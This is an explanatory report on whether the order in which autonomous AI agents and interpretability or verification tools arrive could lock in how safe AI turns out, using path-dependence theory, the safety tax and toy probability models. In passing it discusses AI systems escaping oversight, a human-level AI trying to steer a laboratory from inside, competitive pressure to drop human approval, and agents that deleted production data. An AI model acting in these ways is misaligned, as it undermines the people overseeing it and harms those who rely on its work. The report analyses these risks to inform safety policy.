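# Does the order in which AI capabilities arrive lock in how safe AI turns out?

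## What the question asks

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are gaining the ability to act on their own. Meanwhile, researchers are developing ways to examine how those systems work internally and to check what companies and governments claim about them. The question is whether it matters which of these becomes good enough to use first, and whether that order could fix how safe AI is for decades or permanently. The question belongs to AI safety, but most of its concepts come from economics and political science, where scholars have argued since the 1980s about how much early events constrain later ones.

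Autonomy is an AI system's ability to carry out long tasks with real effects without a person directing each step. An assistant that books and pays for a family's flights on its own has more autonomy than one that lists flights and waits for a click. AI systems already have substantial autonomy, though it is uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. However, they fail on 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the process of running a trained model to produce answers.

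Interpretability covers methods for finding out what a model is computing by examining its internals, rather than by asking it or watching what it does. If a bank's model turns down a loan, the bank could use these methods to check whether the model relied on the applicant's income or postcode.

Verification tools let someone check a claim about a system without trusting whoever makes the claim. With a breathalyser, for example, a police officer need not take the driver's word. For AI, these tools include machine-checked proofs, in which a small program checks every step of an argument, and inspections of computing hardware.

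An agent that works alone for a week can do more damage before anyone notices than one that stops for approval every few minutes. Interpretability and verification might help people notice in time, which is why people care whether they arrive before agents that can work alone for that long.

### Two senses of "first"

Here, a safety tool comes "first" if it is ready before autonomy reaches the level at which people need the tool, not merely if it has the earlier date. Suppose a company has a working interpretability method in 2027 and an agent that can run its payroll unsupervised in 2029. If the method can explain why a model chose a particular word but not a month of payroll decisions, the company has an agent it can't inspect, so autonomy came first even though the method is two years older.

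People who worry about this often say they want AI to come later. In *“Slower tech development” can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now*, Michael Aird distinguishes three possible reasons for this. Ordering is the hope that a risky technology will arrive after a specific development that makes it less risky. Gradualness is the hope that it will arrive in many small steps, giving people warning signs and a clearer picture of the technology while they can still prepare. Distance from now is the hope for more time for whatever protective work is under way.

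For someone who cares about ordering, the date matters only because a longer wait usually makes it likelier that the protective development arrives first. If that likelihood is the same either way, it makes no difference whether the wait is 5 years or 50. A reader commenting on Aird's post gave a clear example from biotechnology: it would be better for cheap benchtop DNA printers to arrive after decent systems for screening what people print.

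The reasons also support different actions. Ordering is a reason to speed up the protective technology, or to arrange for AI development to slow down if safety work lags, whereas distance from now is a reason to slow everything. Aird thought extra time was a less targeted protection than a good ordering, but also less brittle, because it leaves room for norms and institutions that nobody has thought of yet. His "ordering" covers only technologies. Rules and institutions can also arrive early or late, and will need separate treatment.

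### Path dependence, contingency and lock-in

In *Path Dependence*, Puffert explains that an economy is path-dependent when its present state depends on the results of earlier periods as well as current conditions. Two countries with the same technology, wealth and tastes today could still develop differently because of an event a generation ago.

Page (2006), in another essay called *Path Dependence*, complained that the phrase had become "a trendy way to say that history matters", and separated its different meanings. He gave the punning name "phat dependence" to processes in which past events matter but their order does not. If AI development is like this, order is not decisive. The world might need both capable agents and good interpretability, and go badly wrong without the second, yet it might make no lasting difference which came first.

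Page also distinguished outcome dependence, in which the past affects what happens in a given period, from equilibrium dependence, in which the past affects the long-run pattern. His example is the westward expansion of the United States. Whether farmers, ranchers, gold rushers or trappers went first would have affected which regions filled up in 1852. But he suggests that people would eventually have moved from Ohio to California with or without the gold strike near Sutter's Mill.

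Contingency is the degree to which something could easily have gone another way. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, turned this into a number. Take some feature of the world and an event that helped to bring it about. If the feature lasts for a time T given the event, and ΔT of that is time it would not otherwise have had, then

contingency = ΔT / T

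A contingency of 1 means that the feature's whole duration depends on the event, and 0 means that the event made no difference to how long the feature lasted. Suppose an early breakthrough leads governments to require inspections of advanced AI, and the requirement lasts 40 years. If they would otherwise have adopted the same requirement ten years later, with the same end date, the breakthrough's contingency is 10/40, or a quarter. So a safeguard can last a long time even if its duration depends little on the order of early events.

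Lock-in is the hardest of these terms to define. The philosopher Toby Ord, in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, described it as the point at which key aspects of a civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman at Forethought, rejected that approach because it requires someone to say who has which options, which is unclear when the actors include systems designed not to seek certain changes. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, which the paper takes to mean AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person.) The paper instead counts a feature of the future as locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand, and a much smaller set of possibilities has any real probability afterwards.

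Lock-in need not be bad under this definition, which would cover a permanent guarantee of basic rights as well as a permanent dictatorship. Finnveden and colleagues concede that the definition doesn't distinguish a society frozen by a rash decision from one that has reflected at length and is unlikely to change its mind.

The philosopher William MacAskill adopted their definition, as the best he knew of, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He objected to "cannot escape" because it misses central cases, in which people in power may be able to change course but never do. But he also noted that "notable" and "significantly" set no clear boundary between lock-in and ordinary path dependence. He therefore works with three conditions. An effect must be path-dependent, meaning that it could easily not have occurred had history gone differently (close to what others call contingency).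 It must be extremely persistent, lasting for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifespan. And it must be predictable in value, so that knowing about it changes how good we expect the far future to be.

MacAskill's test for lock-in is very strict. An AI industry stuck with uninspectable systems from 2030 to 2070 would not meet it, but would still be a serious matter for anyone alive in those years. The cases that most worry Finnveden and colleagues would also last millions of years. Because this report also uses "lock-in" for periods of decades, any claim of lock-in needs a stated period.

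### Four claims that often travel together

Pierson (2000) combines three claims in one sentence of *Increasing returns, path dependence, and the study of politics*: sequence matters, small events can have large consequences, and some courses of action are almost impossible to reverse. Arguments about AI tend to combine claims in the same way, so four claims need separating.

The near-term claim is that the order in which capabilities arrive changes the risk in the years just after AI becomes autonomous. If firms deploy agents before anyone can inspect them, harmful behaviour is more likely to go unnoticed until inspection is possible. This is outcome dependence in Page's sense. It is the easiest of the four claims to accept, and it can be true even if all the problems are fixed by 2050.

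The destination claim is that order also changes where things settle. This takes more argument, because something has to make the effect last after the missing tool arrives. *When Order Affects Performance* (Bednar and Page, 2018) models one candidate mechanism, in which people bring behaviour learned under earlier institutions into new ones, so how well an institution works depends on what came before it. For example, engineers who have spent ten years running agents without inspection might treat a new inspection tool as a nuisance. The better-known candidate is increasing returns, where a technology becomes more worth adopting as more people adopt it.

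The permanence claim is that society will not leave the destination once it gets there. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney calls a state persistent if the probability of leaving it is low per unit of time. Persistence is therefore a matter of degree. A state with a constant 1% chance of ending each year lasts a century on average, but not forever. Tarsney adds that reaching one state instead of another makes a lasting difference only if the alternative is persistent too. If society would have drifted from the bad state to the good one within a few years anyway, reaching the good one early brings little benefit.

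The choice claim is that people can pick the order. Tarsney treats this as a separate factor, tractability, and his two kinds of doubt about influencing the far future also apply here. Nobody may have the power to change the order (a control problem), or somebody may have that power but be unable to tell which action would improve the order (an epistemic problem). Tarsney finds the epistemic kind of doubt far more plausible.

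Others are more hopeful. In *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), Forethought writes that the order of AI's early effects on society "might be pretty malleable" and proposes investing in some kinds of technology ahead of others, such as tools that help people coordinate. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* is gloomier. It forecasts that AI will make most areas of capabilities research ten times faster before it does the same for safety research, but it also proposes changing the order, partly by giving safety researchers privileged access to AI tools. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, 2026). Calls like these show that people want to choose the order, though it is unclear whether they can.

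Accepting one of the four claims does not commit anyone to the rest, with one exception. Page points out that if the long-run pattern depends on the past, at least some outcomes along the way must too, though the reverse does not follow. For example, the order in which capabilities arrive could permanently determine how safe AI turns out even if no one can influence that order, or the order could be easy to influence but hardly matter after ten years.

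### A toy example

Some arithmetic makes the differences easier to see. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them.

Suppose that an adequate safety tool arrives at a rate of 0.2 a year and dangerous autonomy at a rate of 0.4 a year. A constant rate of 0.2 means that, in any short stretch of time, the chance of arrival is 0.2 times the length of the stretch in years, however long people have already waited. The average wait is 1/0.2, or 5 years, for the tool, and 2.5 years for autonomy. If the two arrive independently, the chance that the tool comes first is its share of the combined rate:

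P(tool first) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4) = 1/3

Suppose all goes well in that case. In the other two-thirds of cases, autonomy comes first, and society enters a bad state in which agents do important work that nobody can check. Society escapes this state at a rate of 0.1 a year, so the chance that it is still there after t years is e^(−0.1t), which is 37% after 10 years and 0.7% after 50. The 37% illustrates the near-term claim. With these numbers, the order matters a great deal for a decade but doesn't change the eventual outcome, because society always escapes in the end.

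Suppose that escape becomes impossible ten years after autonomy arrives. The overall chance of a permanent bad state is then 2/3 × 37%, or about 25%. This figure combines the destination claim and the permanence claim. To separate them, suppose instead that the escape rate falls to 0.01 a year after year 10, rather than to zero. Fifty years after autonomy arrives, the overall chance of being stuck is about 16% and still falling slowly, so the effect of order lasts for several lifetimes but is not permanent.

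Doubling the tool's rate to 0.4 makes the race even and lowers the chance of a permanent bad state from 25% to about 18%. That drop represents the choice claim, since it assumes somebody can double the rate. Other changes to the same model give the following results.

| Change to the model | Autonomy comes first | Permanent bad state |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 25% |
| Tool's rate doubled | 50% | 18% |
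| Autonomy's rate halved | 50% | 18% |
| Both rates halved | 67% | 25% |
| Escape rate doubled | 67% | 9% |
| Escape possible for 20 years, not 10 | 67% | 9% |

Halving both rates doubles the average waits but doesn't improve the outcome, which is a numerical example of Aird's point about dates. The last two rows, which may be more surprising, show that in this model, making the bad state easier to leave or keeping the exit open for longer helps more than winning the race more often.

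In the model, lock-in also happens by degrees. The chance of a permanent bad state starts at 25%. It drops to zero if the tool arrives first and rises to 37% if autonomy arrives first. By year 10 of the bad state, it is either zero or 100%. The weakest assumption is probably that the tool and autonomy arrive independently. Autonomous AI might do safety research that brings the tool sooner, or potential profits from agents might draw researchers away from the tool.

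Some people think the order in which capabilities arrive decides how safe AI turns out, because it soon becomes impossible to change course. Others expect much the same outcome whatever the order. They think the course can still change later, because accidents and pressure from customers and governments keep leading developers to the same safeguards. A third group accepts that order matters but doubts that anyone knows which capabilities to speed up or slow down, or could do so without changing the pace of the others.

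## The view that the order of arrival decides the outcome

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version of this view in *Existential Risks* (2002). He thought it was probably impossible to stop people developing a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because no ban would be fully effective. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach could be fatal if the technology is tiny machines that copy themselves in the wild. But people have some power over how fast different technologies develop, and potentially over their sequence. Bostrom therefore proposed differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. In biology, for example, that would mean developing vaccines and sensors before new weapons.

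He used the idea to compare superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in almost every field, with advanced nanotechnology, which could build objects atom by atom. He preferred superintelligence to come first because it could help people quickly develop defences against dangerous nanomachines, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. In a passage of his 2014 book *Superintelligence* headed "Preferred order of arrival", he added that superintelligence would virtually eliminate natural risks such as asteroid impacts.

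Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence brings a 20% risk of catastrophe, nanotechnology brings a 10% risk, and a superintelligence that goes well removes the risk from nanotechnology. If superintelligence comes first, the total risk is 20%. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, so the total risk is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8), or 28%, and the 8-point difference comes only from the order.

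This calculation assumes that superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives, but it might be less dangerous if people had longer to learn how to control it. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to the book, Bostrom judged the risks of waiting without AI to be low compared with the risk of the transition itself. So he had reason to want superintelligence before nanotechnology but also control methods before superintelligence, and these goals can conflict. *Differential technological development: some early thinking* describes a simple model in which faster AI progress could easily reduce the total risk of the worst catastrophes, but different values for some inputs that are very hard to estimate could reverse the result.

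### Why order could matter even if everything gets built

Anders Sandberg thinks the order in which technologies arrive matters, even if people will eventually build all the important ones. Bostrom conjectured that they will eventually obtain all the important capabilities technology can offer, unless research and development effectively stop. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg points out that this conjecture in effect denies path dependence in the very long run.

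One reason the order matters is that people have to live through the gap between a danger and the protection against it. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and if they had come first, they would have prevented massive pandemics in the Americas. Vaccines did arrive eventually, but only after many people had died. A bad enough gap could also lead to a catastrophe that ends technological development. The conjecture makes an exception for that case, in which the missing protection never arrives.

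Early technologies also change the conditions for later ones. Sandberg notes that the first to arrive may take most of the investment, set the standards, influence the law and attract users who draw in more users. Protection also often works less well when engineers add it late. In the 1960s, for example, the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, which are locks against unauthorised use. Many in the armed forces resented them, implementation lagged for years, and officers may have deliberately set the codes to strings of zeros. Such a delay is dangerous while it lasts, but it is evidence for the near-term claim rather than for a permanent effect.

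In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) turned Bostrom's idea into a principle for governments and research funders, who would delay technologies that increase risk and favour those that reduce it. The researchers sort risk-reducing technologies into three kinds. Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself. Interpretability might be one, if it helped a company correct an agent before release. Defensive technologies leave the risky technology unchanged but limit the harm, as better bank security would if someone used an agent to steal. Substitutes offer similar benefits with less risk. An assistant that drafts payments for a person to approve might be a substitute for one that sends them without approval.

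Their model is climate policy, where low-emission technologies can replace fossil fuels. Sandberg says the price of solar panels falls by 20% each time the total volume shipped doubles. At that rate, ten doublings cut the price by almost 90%, so early support can have a large effect on timing. But solar power became competitive long after fossil fuels had become dominant. Their summary, *Differential technology development: preprint on the concept*, says the approach may still be useful late in the spread of some harmful technologies. Anyone who thinks that order decides the outcome therefore has to explain why the late arrival of safer technology would be harder to make up for in AI than in energy.

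The principle also requires that people can foresee a technology's effects and change its timing. Sandbrink and colleagues found both "sometimes viable", and the peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), reached a similar conclusion. Sandberg adds a reason for optimism: a single funder can start a protective technology, whereas stopping a risky one requires everyone to hold back.

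### The safety tax

Owen Cotton-Barratt has an explanation of why AI might be less forgiving. It starts from the safety tax, the extra investment needed to make a technology safe at a given level of capability. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, treats it as a ratio:

safety tax = S / C

Here C is the total investment in capabilities so far, and S is the total safety investment needed at that level. If a company has spent $100 million on capabilities and needs $10 million of safety work, its safety tax is 10%.

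The safety tax changes as the technology advances. Builders can largely solve fire risk by using fire-resistant materials, whereas computer security needs continual work because new systems create new openings for attackers. Cotton-Barratt expects the tax on a typical dangerous technology to start low, because a weak technology can't do much harm, then peak while people are still working out how to make the technology safe, and then settle at the cost of applying what they have learned. A tax that never exceeds 0.1% should be fairly easy to pay, but if safety ever needs 1,000 times as much investment as capabilities, that will take very serious coordination. A sudden peak may also be harder to deal with than a gradual one.

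*AI safety tax dynamics* (2024) argues that AI is unusual because early systems change how hard it is to make later ones safe. Better AI might help people do research and negotiate treaties, whereas better solar panels don't help with either.

He expects AI eventually to do most of the research on both capabilities and safety. The amount of useful work will then depend on how well AI does each kind, as well as on how much money people spend. Cotton-Barratt makes this argument in words, but a simple formula captures it. Suppose that AI multiplies the output of each dollar of capabilities research by a, and of each dollar of safety research by b. A tax of T then becomes

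T × a / b

If the safety tax starts at 10% and AI makes capabilities research ten times as productive but safety research only twice as productive, the tax rises to 50%. If the multipliers are swapped, it falls to 2%. So even if AI ends up equally good at both kinds of research, a world that automates capabilities research first goes through a period when the safety tax is much higher.

AI could also make a high tax easier to pay by helping companies or countries coordinate. Suppose two rival companies face a tax of 50%. Each would pay if it knew the other was paying, but neither can check. An AI tool that let each company verify the other's spending could solve the problem, but only if it arrived before the peak. If it arrived five years after the peak, the tax would already have fallen.

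Cotton-Barratt thinks the peak probably comes with mild-to-moderate superintelligence, when AI is somewhat better than humans at research and strategic planning. He thinks AI has few ways to cause an existential catastrophe (one that destroys humanity's long-term prospects) before then. A system about as smart as a person would struggle to build an independent power base, or to run a leading AI laboratory in secret, given the computing power required. It might try to steer an existing laboratory from inside, but the laboratory would be watching for that and would control the hardware.

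He expects the tax to have fallen again by the time of strong superintelligence. Less advanced systems will have worked out much of the theory, and people will have had a lot of practice making dangerous systems safe. There may also be better designs that need less oversight.

Before superintelligence, AI's ability to automate each field improves at human speed, so no field can get too far ahead. Strong superintelligence can probably automate them all. Progress in different fields is most likely to diverge between those two stages, when AI might be superhuman at some kinds of research but not at others. Cotton-Barratt admits that this could favour safety research just as well as capabilities research. But he suspects that capabilities research will be easier to automate early, because researchers can measure its success more easily and because safety research may need a kind of philosophical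 skill.

One commenter on the post doubted that AI would acquire that skill without special effort, and put the chance at 30 or 40% even for a superintelligence that did what its developers intended. Cotton-Barratt replied that his argument didn't require skill in every area of philosophy. He said safety researchers need to reason well about questions with factual answers that nobody can yet test, and developers could select for this ability using toy problems with known answers. His reply is reasonable, but skill at toy problems might not carry over to real ones.

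Cotton-Barratt says that he is "not super confident" in his picture and would be glad to hear from anyone who puts the peak elsewhere. His earlier post also lists ways the model could fail. One is that some safety work may be possible only after AI reaches a certain level of capability, which is a problem for anyone who wants safety to come first. For example, a team can't study how an agent goes wrong over a week of work until an agent can work that long.

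The peak safety tax may also be lower than it looks. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated?*, a post on the EA Forum, proposes using expensive, very safe agents only for the fewer than 1% of tasks that could cause a catastrophe. If such an agent cost 11 times as much as an ordinary one and did 1% of the work, the average cost would rise by only 10%. However, this would require a reliable way to tell which tasks are dangerous, which would also have to be developed in time.

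However, the period before the peak may do more damage than the tax suggests. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Order of AI Risks Matters* (2023) argues that AI could overwhelm existing institutions before it surpasses human ability, and that people will need those institutions to manage later risks. If so, the early years could require little safety research and still leave governments less able to coordinate when the peak arrives.

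Some AI company leaders have similar worries. In a signed statement that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reproduced in his newsletter, they warn that capabilities may accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems, and that society may need the option to buy time. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. In Cotton-Barratt's model, a delay helps only if safety research or coordination improves in the meantime.

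Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) recommends speeding up protective tools. It suggests that even a small speed-up could be crucial if it makes a protective capability arrive before a dangerous one that would otherwise have come first. Such a change in order is most plausible when the two would have arrived close together.

The order of arrival has a permanent effect only if something irreversible happens around the time the tax peaks. In Cotton-Barratt's picture the tax falls after that, so a society that got through the peak with flawed but controllable systems could fix them more easily later.

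### Intelligence sequencing

In the most extreme version of this view, the order of arrival can lock in the outcome without a catastrophe. Williams (2025), in *Intelligence Sequencing and the Path-Dependence of Intelligence Evolution*, compares a world where AGI comes first with one where decentralised collective intelligence (networks that solve problems together without central control) does. He expects a few systems to compete for power and accumulate resources if AGI comes first, and lasting cooperation if the networks do. He argues that either course reinforces itself and becomes irreversible beyond a threshold. He therefore favours delaying AGI through treaties and funding decentralised research over relying on controlling AGI after it arrives.

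This would be an important result if it followed from his mathematics, but it doesn't. His most general model is

dS/dt = f(S, λ)

where S is how centralised intelligence is and λ stands for outside constraints, such as regulation. This means only that the rate of change depends on the current state and the constraints, which is true of a great many processes, reversible ones included. Whether this one is irreversible depends on f, and Williams never specifies f. He simply states that it has thresholds beyond which one side's dominance becomes irreversible or self-stabilising.

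He also borrows an equation from evolutionary game theory:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(P_C − P_D)

Williams concludes that if competing AI agents dominate early, competition gets locked in. But if the payoffs for cooperating and competing are fixed, a head start affects only how long the strategy with the higher payoff takes to spread. Suppose that 1% of agents cooperate at first and that the payoff for cooperating is 0.1 a year higher than the payoff for competing. The share that cooperates reaches 50% after about 46 years and keeps rising towards 100%.

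The head start decides the outcome only if agents gain more from cooperating as more of them cooperate. That is plausible, since a network is often more useful when it has more members. This effect would create a tipping point, and whoever was ahead early on might win for good. But Williams would have to show that the effect exists in AI, and he doesn't include it in the equation.

In his remaining model, newcomers join the AGI side with a probability equal to its share of existing connections. Suppose the AGI side has 60 of 100 connections and each newcomer adds one. The expected total after the next newcomer is 60.6 out of 101, which is still 60%. Early luck can have a lasting effect on the shares, but there is no threshold beyond which one side takes over. Such a threshold would require newcomers to favour the larger side by more than its share.

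Williams supports the claim with a comparison to physics. He describes changes such as the formation of a Bose-Einstein condensate, a state of very cold matter, as difficult or impossible to reverse, but warming a condensate turns it back into an ordinary gas.

He also accepts that a strong enough outside intervention could reverse the course. He therefore isn't using "irreversible" strictly, and he doesn't estimate how strong the intervention would have to be. He proposes testing the theory with simulations, historical case studies and data on AI research networks, but reports no results. AI development may have the thresholds he describes, but for now they are assumptions.

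### What the view has to show

The order of arrival decides the outcome only if a tool is useful for a limited time, something is lost if it arrives after that, and there is a reason nobody makes up for the loss later.

A tool has a window only if it would work much less well after some point. Cotton-Barratt's peak creates one for coordination tools. There may be another for reading a model's chain of thought (the text it writes while working towards an answer), because later designs might let models do more of their reasoning without writing it out. If an interpretability tool would work equally well in 2028 and 2038, getting it in 2038 leaves people exposed for ten years, but they haven't missed a window.

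The loss from getting a tool late depends on what people would have done with it. If a company would have released its agents whatever an inspection found, getting the inspection tool late does very little harm. The permissive action links illustrate the problem, since a lock with a code of all zeros gives little protection however early it is installed.

The hardest part of the argument is explaining why the loss would last. The simplest explanation is a catastrophe, which might leave nobody to repair the damage, but then the argument depends on how likely a catastrophe is before the tool arrives. The early arrangement might instead last because users and standards favour it, or because AGI-run institutions keep enforcing it. This doesn't require a disaster, but leaving the arrangement must get harder over time, which doesn't always happen. Fossil fuels, for example, became easier to leave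 as solar panels got cheaper.

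## The view that the outcome is much the same whatever the order

Some people think outside pressure will push AI developers towards much the same result, whichever capability or safety tool arrives first. They expect AI to follow the pattern of solar power, which is gaining on fossil fuels despite its late start.

People who hold this view disagree about the result. Optimists expect pressure from accidents, customers and regulators to eventually make developers adopt adequate safeguards. Pessimists expect developers to settle on the most capable designs because of competition, whether or not anyone can inspect those designs.

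### Finding mistakes in time

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the strongest case for the hopeful form in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They reject technological determinism and think people's choices could still lead to very different futures, so they wouldn't call their view convergence. But if they are right that change will be slow, even safeguards developed late will usually be ready in time.

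They divide technological change into four stages. Invention produces a new method, and innovation turns it into a product. Adoption is the decision to use the product. Diffusion is the wider process by which its use spreads and workplaces, laws and habits change to fit. Benefits and harms come mainly from use, so a sudden advance in a laboratory needn't cause a sudden rise in danger. Electric generators did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factories first had to change their layouts and how they organised work.

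A slow rollout gives people time to notice mistakes. A sepsis prediction tool from the medical software company Epic looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such failures are a major reason organisations that make high-stakes predictions about individuals, such as who will commit a crime, still mostly use simple, decades-old statistical models.

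Failures also create demand for safeguards. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading may have played a part, stock markets adopted new protections such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo became the leader. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped cause these results. The sample is small, though, and in 2025 they couldn't yet say how much Tesla's aggressive approach would hurt the company.

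Narayanan and Kapoor rely on regulation as well as markets. American meatpackers, mines and steamboat companies neglected safety when the harm fell on other people, and Narayanan and Kapoor say these races to the bottom ended once regulation made the companies pay for it. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis trust markets more. They think markets usually leave a bad path if someone can profit from a better one.

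Social media is a harder case for the hopeful view. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that social media companies probably neglected safety and that regulators were slow to act, partly, they say, because researchers still dispute what recommendation algorithms do to users, whereas people can usually trace a car crash to a faulty product. An agent that nobody can inspect may be more like the algorithm than the car. If the agent underpays some staff for a year, the company may never connect the complaints to it, and so won't look for a better inspection tool. The hopeful view relies on demand to produce such tools, but in these cases the demand depends partly on already having them.

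### Speed and diffusion in 2026

Evidence published in 2026 supports the claim that economic change is slow. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) reported his team's tests of models that three leading companies released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability includes giving consistent results, coping with small changes in the environment, recognising failure, and failing in ways that people can repair. An agent with 70% accuracy is useful if it always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks, but much less useful if it might fail at any of them.

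Coding agents spread very quickly, yet they haven't replaced software engineers. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of the job. The rest is working out what to build and taking responsibility for what the company releases. If AI made the coding ten times faster and changed nothing else, the whole job would still take 70% as long as before.

Measures of adoption are harder to interpret. Shimabukuro (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that 88% of organisations had adopted AI and that generative AI had reached 53% of adults within three years of ChatGPT's launch, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to this kind of statistic in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, arguing that having access to a product is different from using it for much. They noted that almost a year after ChatGPT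 first offered models that reason at length, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on a given day. Their point is fair, but the figure is from 2025 and is weak evidence of how heavily people use agents now.

The 2025 essay also argued that a system would have to prove itself in less important work before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions. This premise is harder to defend. By July 2026 Narayanan was describing companies that had rushed to automate business processes without waiting for proof of reliability and were now discovering the harm, including agents that deleted production data. The companies do seem to be learning from the damage, as the hopeful view predicts, but companies notice deleted data quickly.

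AI research has also sped up. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a report that Anthropic commissioned from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores improved as much in the last year as they previously would have in two years. It attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with writing code, with substantial uncertainty.

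Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this, since their argument is about how fast people put AI to use. They make an exception for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems with little or no human help. In a footnote in *AI as Normal Technology*, they conceded that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if that happened. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and plan to measure progress towards self-improvement regularly. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers written by leading AI agents.

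Slow diffusion also gives little protection against misuse. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan note that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for an organisation to change how it works. Defenders often have to wait for such changes, and many schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly protected. They favour investing in resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, but admit that the US government has done little of this so far.

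### Competition and the loss of human approval

The political scientist Allan Dafoe described the mechanism behind the bleak form in a 2015 paper on technological determinism. He argued that one group can have real freedom to shape a technology over a short period, but that military and economic competition narrows the options over longer periods and larger scales. A country that turns down a powerful technology must either copy the countries that accept it or risk losing wars or markets to them. Competition can therefore lead to an overall result that nobody wants.

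Japan's rulers, for example, tightly restricted foreign contact for more than two centuries. After American warships arrived in 1853, the country built a modern army, navy and industry within a few decades. The restrictions had lasted only while stronger rivals stayed away.

The writer Gwern Branwen applied similar reasoning to AI design in the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI gives advice and leaves the action to a person, as a map app suggests a route but doesn't drive. Many people hoped that developers could stay safe by building only tools. Branwen argued that agents would outcompete tools because they don't have to wait for a person and because acting makes them better at learning. An agent can choose which experiment to run, which data to collect and how to use its computing power, whereas a tool is limited to what people give it.

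Suppose a company makes 1,000 payments a day, and a person takes two minutes to approve each one. That is about 33 hours of work a day, or $1,000 at $30 an hour. Approval pays for itself only if it saves the company more than $1,000 a day. If most of the cost of mistakes falls on other people, a competitor can drop the approval step and charge less, even when the step is worth having for society as a whole. This calculation is the same whether the approval system or the autonomous agent came first.

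Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this argument. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay predicts that a rule requiring a person to approve every action will usually become a rubber stamp or lose out to a less safe design. But they think cheaper forms of oversight can survive, such as audits, automatic shut-offs and strict limits on what an agent can access. So far, agents that work alongside people have done better than Branwen's argument might suggest. Narayanan says an agent can currently have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, doing high-stakes work and running without supervision. But he hopes reliability will improve, and if it does, companies will have less reason to keep a person involved.

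Some researchers suspect that AI systems become harder to monitor as they become more capable, whatever their architecture. If they are right, competition to build more capable systems would make them harder to oversee even if no developer was trying to avoid oversight. This would also support the bleak form of the view.

Much of the disagreement between the two forms is about who can hold competitors responsible for the harm they cause. Inside a country, a regulator can fine a company or take away its licence, but no regulator has the same power over rival countries. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that countries have little reason to race to the bottom on civilian safety, because accidents mostly hurt people at home. But they explicitly leave out military AI, where Dafoe's mechanism is likely to be strongest. Both forms could therefore be right, the hopeful one about civilian products such as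 payroll software and the bleak one about weapons.

### How quickly the starting point stops mattering

Both forms assume that selection pressure outweighs the starting position. A small change to the toy model, in which society could leave the bad state but never the good one, shows what this means. Suppose instead that society moves from the bad state to the good one at a rate of g a year, and from the good state to the bad one at a rate of b a year. The long-run chance of being in the good state is then

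g / (g + b)

The starting state doesn't appear in this formula because its effect fades. After t years, a society that started in the good state is more likely to be in the good state than one that started in the bad state, by e^(−(g + b)t), which shrinks toward zero as t grows. The values below are illustrative.

| Version | g | b | Long-run chance of good state | Difference due to start after 10 years | After 50 years |
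|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful | 0.30 | 0.02 | 94% | 4 points | 0 points |
| Bleak | 0.02 | 0.30 | 6% | 4 points | 0 points |
| Hopeful but ten times slower | 0.03 | 0.002 | 94% | 73 points | 20 points |

The order of arrival matters equally little in the hopeful and bleak versions, though their outcomes are opposite. In the slow version, the long-run outcome is as good as in the hopeful one, but the order still makes a large difference ten years later.

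The two forms also imply different outcomes when a safety tool arrives late. Suppose companies start letting agents run their payrolls in 2027, and a good inspection tool arrives in 2032. On the hopeful view, companies will face five years of errors and lawsuits, and then auditors and insurers will insist on the tool. By 2040 payroll will be about as safe as if the tool had been ready from the start.

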